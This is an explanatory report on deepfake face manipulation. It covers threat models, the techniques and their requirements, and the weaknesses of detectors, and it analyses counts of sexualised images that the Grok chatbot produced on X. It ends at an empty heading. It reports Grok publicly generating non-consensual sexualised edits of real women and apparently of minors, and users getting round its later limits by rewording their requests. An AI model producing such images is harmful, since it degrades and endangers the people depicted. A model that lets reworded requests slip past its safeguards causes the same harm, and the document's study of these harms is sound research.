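# Deepfake face manipulation: who misuses it, whom it harms and how it misleads viewers

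## What face manipulation is and how its threats are described

Face manipulation is any change to a real person's face in an image or video, or the placing of that face in a new scene. Retouchers did it by hand long before computers, and software can now do it from a typed sentence. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports that on New Year's Day 2026, strangers on X asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to alter a woman's photograph to show her in a bikini, and nearly naked pictures of her soon circulated on the site. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) describes a fake television bulletin on Facebook in October 2025 that showed Connolly, the front-runner for the Irish presidency, withdrawing from the race three days before the vote.

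The Connolly video could mislead only people who believed it. Belief mattered little in the Grok case, because the requests were public and anyone who followed the thread knew that software had drawn the body. The word "deepfake" covers both cases, so this difference is easy to miss.

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. Researchers use the terms cheapfake or shallowfake for deceptive media made without machine learning, such as a genuine speech cut to reverse its meaning or an old photograph posted under a false caption, though these may mislead people just as well. Researchers who study sexual images apply this distinction less strictly. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities behind such images, includes pictures made with an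 ordinary editor such as Photoshop in its definition. This seems right, since the person in the picture has little reason to care which program was used.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is the usual term for sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists seven other academic terms for the synthetic kind and uses an eighth. NCII also covers leaked genuine photographs, but below it refers only to synthetic images.

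Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention, and disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. EDMO Ireland, the Irish hub of a European network that monitors such material, called the Connolly video disinformation. Neither term fits the bikini pictures well, since nobody presented them as news.

Many scholars nonetheless include deception in the definition of a deepfake. *The harm of deepfakes* (2025), a review of research on psychological and behavioural effects, defines deepfakes as AI-generated content "created to be recognized as real". For *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan collected 826 peer-reviewed papers and used a language model to classify the 659 that stated or implied a definition. Of these, 94.7% included deceptive intent, 95.3% included replacing one person's identity with another's, and only 9.1% included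 altering a person while keeping their identity, as Grok did to the woman on X (the categories could overlap). The model's reasoning contradicted its answer for 120 papers, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The percentages are therefore best read as approximate, but the gaps are wide enough that a fair amount of mislabelling would not change the overall pattern.

The sorting scheme also leaves out some deepfakes. Liu and colleagues call a deepfake deceptive if its purpose is to mislead people about authenticity, and non-deceptive if someone made it for a legitimate purpose and was open about its being artificial. A sexualised edit, which makes an ordinary photograph of a person sexual with or without nudity, can fit neither category because it can be openly fake and have no legitimate purpose.

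### The six parts of a threat model

Security engineers use a threat model to describe who attacks whom, with what, and to what effect. A threat model for face manipulation needs six parts: the maker, the target, the tool and source material, the channel, the audience and the harm.

| Part | The photograph of Julie Yukari | The video of Catherine Connolly |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Strangers on X | Whoever ran a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" |
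| Target | A 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro | A presidential candidate well ahead in the polls |
| Tool and source material | Grok; one photograph, which her fiancé took | Unnamed AI software; the look of a news bulletin and the likenesses of Connolly and two journalists |
| Channel | Public posts on X | Facebook and YouTube |
| Audience | X users, many of whom could read the request | Irish voters |
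| Harm | Shame, and a wish to hide | Voters might think the election was off |

Some cases don't fit neatly into these cells. Yukari is a musician, so she is not clearly a private individual, meaning a person with no public role. Still, the picture showed her in bed with her cat, and nothing in Reuters' account of the requests concerned her music. Her case also involved more than one maker, because when she protested on X, a crowd of imitators asked Grok for more explicit versions.

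The Connolly video copied other people's faces as well as hers. It opened with a copy of a newsreader from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, and later showed a copy of RTÉ's political correspondent announcing that the election was cancelled. The deception relied on RTÉ's credibility at least as much as on Connolly's face. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that YouTube also removed the video and the channel that carried it, and that Connolly called the video a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters". The harm in her column is only a possible one, because views measure how many people the video reached, and some viewers may not have believed it.

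### Where researchers' expectations came from

In late 2017 a Reddit user with the name "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which machine learning had put celebrities' faces on the performers' bodies. This technique is a face swap, and the username became the word for the whole class of techniques. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018. By then, according to VICE's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn*, users had also begun to share videos of high-school girlfriends and other private citizens.

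Celebrities were probably the first targets because face swaps at the time needed many pictures. A *New York Times* reporter used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his own face on Pratt's body, and the result was semi-realistic. Chesney and Citron (2019) give this example in *Deep Fakes*, the law review article that did most to set out what people should fear from the technology. They also quote a man who made a sex video of a girl from his high school using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts, whereas Grok needed only one picture of Yukari.

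Chesney and Citron divide the harms into harms to individuals or organisations and harms to society. Individuals face exploitation, which includes extortion, the use of a person's sexual identity for someone else's gratification, and images meant to terrify. They also face sabotage, in which a fake makes its target lose a job, a business deal or a relationship. The harms to society include distorted public debate, manipulated elections, public panic, and damage to diplomacy and national security.

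The Connolly video closely fits what Chesney and Citron's article calls "decisional chokepoints", short windows in which people make a choice they can't take back. Their examples are an election and a professional sports draft. A fake released during such a window can sway the choice even if everyone learns the truth a day later.

Most of the article was a forecast, but the sexual abuse it described had already happened to real women, whose pictures users had collected. Nearly all its political deepfakes were hypothetical, introduced with "imagine" or "could". The only political case with real consequences was a crude fake from 2018 that seemed to show Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. In the genuine picture, she was tearing a shooting target.

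Researchers who build detection software focused on the political threat. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that address a particular threat, 276 (71.0%) concern video of public figures, 111 concern cloned voices, and only one concerns sexual images that ordinary people make of people they know. Raza traces this pattern to the two sources above, arguing that the Reddit videos led researchers to picture a deepfake as a recognisable face on the wrong body, and that Chesney and Citron gave them a reason to worry about it. This account is slightly unfair to Chesney and Citron, who discuss the exploitation of private women before they discuss elections.

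Detection research has kept focusing on public figures because researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are shared collections of test material. Ten of the thirteen benchmarks that Raza examined consist of public figures' faces, and none contains non-consensual intimate images (NCII) made by victims' peers. Nobody can publish a collection of such images as they can clips of celebrities, so a student who wants comparable results ends up working on celebrities.

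Raza's count is imprecise, partly because it classified papers by keyword rules without a separate check by human readers. It also under-samples venues for research on security and on how people use technology, where more of the work on NCII appears. A paper can also be classified as being about public figures because of its test data, even though its method might work equally well on a classmate's face. Raza found almost no evidence on whether detectors tested on public figures also work on private individuals. Better sampling would shrink the ratio of 276 to 1, but only a very large error would reverse it.

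The inheritance shaped what counts as success as well as the choice of subject. The standard task is to label a video real or fake. A correct label would have been valuable on the night the Connolly bulletin appeared, but the audience for the pictures of Yukari already knew they were fake.

### Harm with and without a deceived audience

Manipulated images cause harm through deception only when someone sees the image, takes it for real, and then thinks or acts differently. For example, a voter may stay at home, or an employer may turn down an applicant.

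Harm without deception does not depend on anyone believing the image is real. An image can degrade a person by turning her body into material for other people's amusement. It can intimidate her by showing what strangers can do to her and may do again. It can also taint her, when people connect her with the scene and treat her worse for it although none of them thinks she took part. Yukari told Reuters that she felt "shame for a body that is not even mine". A rough test for separating these harms from those that depend on deception is to imagine a perfectly reliable "fake" label on every copy of the image and ask what harm would remain.

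A deepfake can harm someone who knows it is false, such as a woman who receives a fake sex video as a threat. Chesney and Citron blur this point when they introduce the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They say that in all their earlier examples the harm came from using a deepfake "to convince people that fictional things really occurred", but those examples include sex videos made for the maker's own gratification and others that they call "cruel weapons".

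For *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos of people who had not consented. Labeling the videos as fictional made non-sexual deepfakes seem less harmful, but not pornographic ones. These are bystanders' opinions, so they show where the public thinks the harm lies but don't measure it. Kugler and Pace conclude from them that the law should treat pornographic deepfakes like leaked genuine images and leave most others to defamation law, which covers false statements. Sobel, in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, finds that the typical statute against deepfakes already goes further than either privacy or defamation law, because it bans material that neither reveals a true fact nor asserts a false one.

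*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that women faced blame and social sanctions even when people knew the content was fake, which is evidence of taint. The same women feared above all that a fake would spread quickly and be taken as proof. One image can therefore do harm both by tainting its target and by deceiving viewers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, states that with non-consensual synthetic content "the generated artifact is itself the harm", but it also describes victims who have to prove that the pictures are false. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states more cautiously that identifying intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm.

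Research on the two kinds is very uneven. Of the 28 papers in *The harm of deepfakes*, ten study the consequences of deception, such as false memories and changed attitudes. Four are listed under harm to mind and behaviour, but only two of those are about victims of sexual deepfakes. The other two are experiments on how people feel after learning that a deepfake fooled them.

Philosophers classify these threats in other ways. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) separates moral harms from epistemic ones, which damage what people know, and holds that a deepfake can wrong someone even if it harms nobody. This division does not match the one between deceived and undeceived audiences, because a ruined reputation counts as a moral harm even though it may depend entirely on viewers' false beliefs.

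*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) offers a more detailed scheme. Drawing mostly on the deepfake literature, it sorts harms by the type of damage into seven categories: reputational, sexual, child sexual abuse imagery, security, representational, misinformation, and illocutionary. Illocutionary harm covers having to speak against one's will, for instance to deny something one never did.

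Some of these harms depend on viewers believing the fake. Misinformation does, but abuse imagery of children causes harm even if nobody is deceived. Other categories include both kinds of harm. Reputational harm covers invented scandals, which people must believe, and ridicule, which works even when the audience knows the image is fake. Security harm covers fraudulent advertisements that use a celebrity's face, which must fool buyers, and blackmail, where the victim's fear of the picture getting out may be enough. Representational harm, where a model draws a person according to stereotypes in its training data, is mostly separate from the question of deception.

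Bariach and colleagues add two distinctions that apply across the categories. One is between harm from generating an image and harm from distributing it. They place most harm in distribution, reasoning that the maker knows the image is artificial. This assumes that the harm comes from viewers not knowing that, but Yukari's pictures hurt her through distribution even though viewers often knew they were artificial.

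Their other distinction is closer to the label test. Some images, such as nudes, harm the person depicted no matter who sees them. Others depend on context: a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest matters only to people who know about his indictment, and a watermark showing that the picture is synthetic would remove much of the harm. A bikini picture fits badly here too. It contains no nudity, and plenty of people post such pictures of themselves. The harm to Yukari did depend on context, because the picture degraded her by being ordered by strangers without her consent, but a watermark would only have confirmed that it was made this way.

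## How a real person's face is altered, and what each method requires

Altering a face once took hundreds or thousands of photographs and now takes one, largely because current models learn to draw people in general before the maker picks a target. Early software had to learn each face from scratch after the target was chosen.

### Swapping one face for another

The Reddit videos of 2017 relied on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves: an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (the code), and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. For a face swap, the maker gathers pictures of two people, A and B, and trains one encoder E together with two decoders, D_A and D_B. *MesoNet* (2018), an early paper on detecting such videos, describes the training as penalising the difference between each picture and its rebuilt version. In symbols, training makes this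 sum as small as possible:

‖x_A − D_A(E(x_A))‖² + ‖x_B − D_B(E(x_B))‖²

Here x_A and x_B are pictures of A's and B's faces, and the double bars measure how much the rebuilt picture differs from the original.

Because both people share the encoder, it has to encode both faces in the same way. The code has to carry whatever varies from picture to picture, such as pose, expression and lighting, while D_B can hold what stays constant about B's face. To make the swap, the maker puts a frame of A through the encoder and then through B's decoder. The output, D_B(E(x_A)), is B's face with A's expression. Software then merges the new face into the frame and repeats the process for the rest of the video. In the pornographic videos, A was the performer and B the celebrity.

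*DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents the program that dominated face swapping at the time. It needed a video of each person, and more footage generally gave a better result. Training was the most demanding step, and the maker had to repeat it for every new pair of people. *OGAN* (2020) reports that training took several days on high-end graphics cards. Petrov and colleagues did it in about three hours on one consumer card, but their test faces measured only 96 by 96 pixels.

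These swaps often failed at the seam, where the new face had to match the old head in skin tone, shape and lighting. The swapped faces also tended to look too smooth, without moles or wrinkles.

Later programs don't need to be trained on each pair of people. They take a numerical summary of B's face from face-recognition software and feed it to a generator that can already draw faces, so a single picture of B can be enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, tested 14 swapping methods on videos of 1,291 people by checking whether recognition software matched each swapped face to the right person. With the best method, the software did so for 96.9% of swaps in ordinary conditions and 95.1% when pose, expression or lighting varied. Two other methods scored below 16% in ordinary conditions. One of those used diffusion, the newest technique in the test,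 so newer methods are not always better. The test is somewhat lenient, since several methods use recognition software to transfer the likeness. Distorted mouths, visible seams and mismatched skin were still common.

### Making a real face speak

A face swap changes who appears in a scene, while reenactment keeps the person and changes their facial movements to match another performance or, in lip synchronisation, a new soundtrack. Lip synchronisation requires footage of the target and a recording of the words. A neural network links speech sounds to mouth shapes, generates a mouth for each moment of the recording and blends it into the target's face. The resulting video shows the target, often in a real room, saying something they never said.

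A 2017 method for making Barack Obama appear to say new things on video needed 14 hours of his footage. *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (2020) reports good results from three minutes, and *Real-time Neural Radiance Talking Portrait Synthesis via Audio-spatial Decomposition* (2022) reports quality comparable to the Obama method from five minutes. Hardly anyone but a president has 14 hours of well-lit speech on record, but a recorded wedding toast could supply three minutes. The 2020 paper also compares its results with those of a 2019 method that needed only one frame. That method matched the lips to the sound well, but the head moved less naturally and the background could warp.

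The mouth is the weak point in this kind of fake. Familiar signs include lips that don't close on a "p" or a "b" and teeth that change shape between words.

### Redrawing part of a photograph

Diffusion models, which took over image generation from about 2022, learn by undoing damage. Training starts from ordinary pictures and adds random noise in many small steps. Each step follows the rule

x_t = √(1 − β) · x_(t−1) + √β · ε

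where x_t is the picture after step t, ε is fresh random noise and β is a small number that sets how much noise enters. If β stays at 0.02, each step keeps about 99% of the strength of the previous picture, and after 500 steps less than 1% of the original is left. The network learns to predict the noise at every stage. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, while a written description steers the result.

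Inpainting applies diffusion to one part of a photograph. Researchers developed it to restore damaged pictures. The maker marks a region, known as a mask, and the model fills it from noise, guided by the surrounding picture and a short text. If the mask covers the face, the result is a kind of face swap, and Li and colleagues describe several diffusion methods that work this way. If the mask covers something else, the picture keeps the person's real face and usually their real surroundings. The Reddit videos, by contrast, combined a false face with a real body.

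Inpainting requires only one photograph. Its typical faults are a break in texture at the edge of the mask and new material that doesn't match the lighting in the rest of the scene.

### Training a model on one person

Inpainting needs an existing photograph to alter. To generate an image of someone in an invented scene, a model needs some record of what that person looks like. As Bariach and colleagues note, models are more likely to have this record for public figures, whose labelled pictures are common in training data. For anyone else, the person making the deepfake can add it with an identity adapter, a small add-on trained on photographs of one person.

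Most identity adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An image model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction, so that the model uses

W + BA

in place of W. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and multiplying them gives a matrix the same size as W. Suppose W measures 1,024 by 1,024, which makes 1,048,576 weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 1,024 × 8 numbers in B and 8 × 1,024 in A. That makes 16,384 in total, or 1.6% of the original, and training changes only these. So small a correction can hold a likeness because the base model can already draw eyes, skin and hair from any angle. The adapter only has to record how one person differs from people in general.

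Making an adapter that lets an image generator reproduce a real person's likeness takes as few as 20 images, 24 GB of graphics memory and 15 minutes, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from online tutorials and from makers' descriptions of their adapters, and did not test them. Some of the most popular adapters used around 200 images, so 20 may be closer to the minimum for a passable likeness than to the number needed for a good one. Once an adapter is shared, anyone can download it without repeating the work, and Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 models of real people online.

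With an adapter, the maker can generate any scene they describe, though the likeness varies in accuracy. If the training photographs are too few or too similar, the adapter may also reproduce a hairstyle or background as if it were part of the person. Fact-checkers can often expose an edited photograph by finding the original, but this method doesn't work for a scene generated with an adapter because no original exists.

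### Editing by request and animating a photograph

Instruction-based editing takes one photograph and a typed request, and needs no mask or training. *ManipShield* (2025) describes one such system, GPT-Image, as a language model that turns the request into a change for a diffusion editor to make. Another, FLUX-Kontext, keeps track of earlier edits so the user can ask for a series of changes. According to *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026), a test collection of 231,000 edited images, such editors produce seamless changes that fit the rest of the scene.

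Many of these systems redraw the whole picture, including parts the user wanted to keep. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) list altered identity, different lighting, added grain and a slightly cartoonish look as side effects. The result may therefore only resemble the person the user wanted to depict.

Someone making a deepfake needs no special hardware when a company runs the model on its own servers. The company can also refuse a request, which the publisher of a downloadable model cannot do once someone has a copy.

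Video models can animate a single photograph in much the same way. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of sexual images on the message board 4chan, found that most clips lasted five to eight seconds. It reports that a downloadable video model needs 24 GB of memory, compared with 8 GB for an image model. On one commercial service, a clip cost about 17 times as much as a picture. A portrait from the front does not show the person's profile or how they move, so the model has to invent both, and people who know the person may notice.

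### How the fall in requirements changed the targets

| Method | Material showing the target | Skill | Computing power and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder face swap, 2017–2020 | Hundreds of photographs, or a video | Preparing faces, training, blending | A strong graphics card, for three hours to several days per pair of people |
| Lip synchronisation, 2017–2022 | 14 hours of video at first, later three to five minutes | Running research software | Training on each speaker's footage |
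| Inpainting, from about 2022 | One photograph | Marking a region and describing its new content | A graphics card with about 8 GB of memory, usually for a minute or less |
| Identity adapter, 2024 | About 20 photographs | Following a tutorial | 24 GB of graphics memory, for about 15 minutes |
| Instruction-based editing, 2025–2026 | One photograph | Typing a sentence | A phone or computer with internet access, usually for a minute or less |
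| Animation of a photograph, 2025–2026 | One photograph | Typing a sentence | 24 GB of graphics memory or a paid service, usually for some minutes |

Skill is the hardest requirement to measure. For *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), researchers gave people two hours, some recordings and a free choice of tools, and asked them to make a video of a particular person speaking a set sentence. Of the 39 who completed the session, 23.1% produced both picture and sound, 15.4% produced only the picture and 10.2% only the sound. About half produced neither. These results show that making deepfakes was not yet easy for everyone in 2023, even with free tools and tutorials available. They don't show how many people would have failed to alter a photograph, which is easier than making a talking video with a matching voice.

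The early requirements protected most people by accident, because few private individuals had hundreds of clear pictures online and almost none had hours of footage. Each new target also took days of training, so a skilled maker had good reason to choose a face that many others wanted to see. The developer of a general-purpose editor has already done the training, so each new target takes the maker almost no extra work, and it becomes practical to make a picture that only a handful of classmates will see.

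People wanted to make such pictures before they had the means, as the early Reddit forum showed. A maker can now produce a convincing one from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the images and videos they studied showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier research. They attribute this shift partly to falling technical barriers and partly to a forum where users can ask for pictures of people they know. Some of the gap probably also reflects the choice of site, because earlier work included a large site that allowed only celebrities.

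Public figures are at least as vulnerable as before. The newer methods work on them too, and there is still more footage of them than of other people, which helps anyone who wants to fake a long speech or an exact likeness.

### Why detectors miss partial edits

Many detectors learn from camera photographs and from images generated entirely by a model, then give each new picture a single score. A wholly synthetic image can contain traces of generation throughout, but a partial edit may leave them in only a small area. In a full-length portrait of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels, a face of 120 by 160 pixels takes up 1.3% of the picture. Detectors often shrink the picture before examining it, which leaves even fewer traces to find.

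Pandolfini and colleagues ran three detectors of this kind on 337,272 partly or wholly redrawn photographs and 30,620 genuine ones. When the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, all three did little better than guessing. They did much better above 20%, and the best one matched its performance on wholly synthetic images once the edit covered about 65%. However, the newer editing models in the collection had made the smallest edits, averaging 5.5% of the picture, while several older ones averaged 56.4%. The detectors may therefore have done worse on small edits partly because those edits were better made.

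Detectors trained on newer images can still do poorly on local edits, which change only part of a picture. For *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) retrained 14 detectors on wholly synthetic pictures from a current model. The best then reached 96% accuracy on wholly synthetic pictures from several current generators, but none exceeded 63.2% on local edits, where guessing would score 50%. A detector that they tested without retraining did better on these edits, at 70.8%. The edits removed or replaced objects, and altered faces might be easier or harder to detect.

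A detector may correctly flag an altered picture based on the wrong evidence. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that most detectors respond mainly to a faint trace that the software leaves across the whole picture, and hardly at all to the redrawn region. *LocateEdit-Bench* reports that the performance of tools for marking the altered region also drops sharply on instruction-based edits.

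A commercial detector classed some sexual images as genuine photographs, so Cui and colleagues built a second detector for pictures in which only the clothing had changed. It flagged another 2,363 images. Some of these may be false alarms, because the team trained the second detector on only 206 pictures, but the commercial detector was clearly not enough by itself.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on images that had circulated online. For 20 of the edited images, the original photograph was also available, and in 17 of those cases most detectors accepted both versions as real. One pair came from a photograph submitted as proof that someone had cleared a fire hazard. An edit had removed two parked vehicles, and no detector rejected the edited version while accepting the original. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the edits had all been used in practice.

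General-purpose AI models did better in this test than dedicated image detectors, averaging 73.1% against 58.0%. They could use information beyond the pixels. For example, one rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. When cropping removed both the text that made the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, from 12 posts, the share of fakes these models caught fell by 44.8 percentage points. Such information is rarely available for a picture of a private individual. There is no public record of what that person wore on holiday, for instance, so unless the original turns up, a detector has little except the pixels to examine.

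## Sexualised edits of private individuals' photographs

Until late 2025, making a sexualised edit of a real person and showing it to others usually took four steps. The maker found a tool, such as a "nudifier" app, obtained a photograph of the target, generated the picture in private, and posted it somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that each step took some effort and that making a picture was separate from publishing it.

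Grok reduced the four steps to one public request. The chatbot had been on X since December 2024. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), which covers a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, reports that Grok's developer, xAI, opened image editing to all users in December 2025. The tool and the photographs were now on the same site, so a stranger could reply to a woman's post with a line of instructions, and Grok would publish the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

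Use of Grok rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before he shared it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), and on 14 January it announced a ban on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European research group AI Forensics, reports that about half of Grok's pictures showed people in minimal attire at the turn of the year, and fewer than 10% did by 13–14 January. Most of that fall came before the announcement. The paywall, safeguards that X had not yet made public, or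 fading interest may explain it. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. According to OPB, Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, instructed Grok to "assume good intent", and were slow to act when users shared prompts for getting round its limits. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes a reply from Grok's developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, which blames "bad actors" and says it tightened protections promptly. That reply fits the later weeks better than the first ones, when, as AI Forensics observed, users did not need to trick Grok because simple, direct requests worked.

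### How many of Grok's pictures were sexual

The most widely repeated figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 or 9 January, and sorted them with an AI tool. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, counted as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

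A count as small as 101 depends partly on luck, since another random sample would have caught a few more or a few less. For rare events the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so the 95% range is

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the estimate for images that appeared to show children ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. A similar calculation for the 65% figure gives a margin of error of only 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images on an estimate of 3 million.

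Sampling error is thus a minor concern for the larger figure, and the definition matters far more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted any photorealistic person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. Because the Center did not look at the prompts, the 3 million include pictures that Grok generated from text alone and pictures that people requested of themselves. Musk's own bikini picture would count, for example. The figure is a fair estimate of how much sexualised material Grok published, but it overstates the number of edits made without consent by an unknown amount.

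The age estimate is also less reliable because software guessed ages from synthetic pictures, and a generator can easily make an adult look younger or a teenager look older. The true margin of error on the 23,000 figure is probably wider than the sampling range.

Conger and colleagues used a larger sample than the Center but counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimate that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. Leaving out men and children would alone have put their estimate below the Center's.

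An earlier count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), used a simpler test. Bouchaud collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January for AI Forensics and used a Google model to identify what each one showed. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people were women. A manual check of 100 images agreed with these proportions. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, which is 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%. The gap is not surprising, because the samples cover different days and the two teams used different criteria, but it shows how uncertain any figure for children is.

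Comparing hourly rates is another way to check these estimates. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh watched Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. The newspaper's 1.8 million works out at about 8,300 an hour over nine days, and the Center's 3 million at about 11,400 over eleven. These three counts come from separate samples and are within a factor of two of each other, which is decent agreement for work done quickly. DW, the German broadcaster, cites a much lower Reuters figure of 102 requests in ten minutes, or about 600 an hour, but Reuters counted only requests to put someone in a bikini, and only around midday on one Friday.

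### Why 65% and 3% do not measure the same thing

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found a far smaller number. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they gathered 2,039,067 public Grok conversations on X. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. One researcher then read all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. They used a single reader so that fewer people would have to look at the material, but this meant relying on one person's judgement.

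In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without these, the rate is 2.94%. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures create more uncertainty, because X or the users may have deleted the worst material. Even if all of them had qualified, the rate would rise only to about 5.8%.

| Count | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
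| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | A person in a sexual position, underwear or swimwear, whoever asked for the picture | 65% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | A woman in a sexual image | At least 41%, from 525,000 images |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | A person in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | An explicit request for an intimate picture of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

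The Center classified images by how they looked, whereas Fontana and colleagues classified conversations by what the user had asked for, counting only those in which the request was explicit, the target was real and Grok complied. An image of an invented woman in a swimsuit would therefore count towards the 65% but not the 3%. The Center also sampled at the height of the craze, while Fontana and colleagues started a month after X's restrictions. Because of these differences, dividing one percentage by the other doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before January and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. The drop that AI Forensics measured is better evidence of a decline because the same test was applied on both dates.

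Before the surge, Grok was posting about 35,000 images a day. At that rate, 3% would mean roughly 1,000 sexualised edits of real people posted publicly every day, after the company said it had fixed the problem.

The requests suggest how people got past the fix. Conger and colleagues noted that after the January bar, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the Delft data, only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations involve swimwear, whereas 54.1% involve some other sexualised outfit and 60.4% include a request for more revealing clothing. In 28.4%, the user wanted a particular costume and typically attached a second picture of it for Grok to copy. Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change. Many of these instructions look harmless without the photograph, so a filter that checks only for forbidden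 words will let them through.

The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the data who asked Grok for an image. The 170 users who did it more than once account for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active account for 20.3%. Repeat users' true share is probably higher, because the data include only a sample of each day's conversations and some users who appear once will have made other requests outside it. Suspending repeat users would therefore prevent many cases, but the 669 people with a single recorded case would still account for a large share.

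### Whose photographs people use

Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses among the women whose pictures Grok altered, along with what looked like everyday users. The share of everyday users is hard to estimate. Bouchaud reports that a Google model recognised a public figure in only 6% of Grok's images, and infers that the rest mostly show ordinary users or minor influencers. This inference is weak because a model that recognises footballers and presidents will still miss a singer who is famous in only one country, and because some of the people in Grok's images never existed.

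In Bouchaud's data, 95.3% of posts that called on Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under someone else's post. These percentages cover every mention of Grok, including factual questions, and only about a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if users were taking photographs from whoever happened to post one.

Fontana and colleagues tried to classify each target's public role and put 22.7% down as private individuals, slightly fewer than content creators (25.1%) and celebrities (23.9%). This result is weak because the AI model that assigned the roles was right only 52% of the time when the team checked it. Two human annotators also agreed only moderately, and often could not tell a private person from someone who makes a living by posting pictures. The researchers call their 22.7% conservative because some private people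 may have been placed in other categories. But some of the "private individuals" are presumably creators whom the model didn't recognise. It seems safer to say only that private people make up a substantial share of the targets.

Other findings about the targets are more reliable. The model was 99.5% accurate at classifying people's gender presentation, and 80.9% of the targets presented as women. In 85.9% of the conversations, the user had one particular person in mind. No one person accounted for a large share of the conversations, and the two most frequently named celebrities appeared in only 28 each.

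### A board for requests

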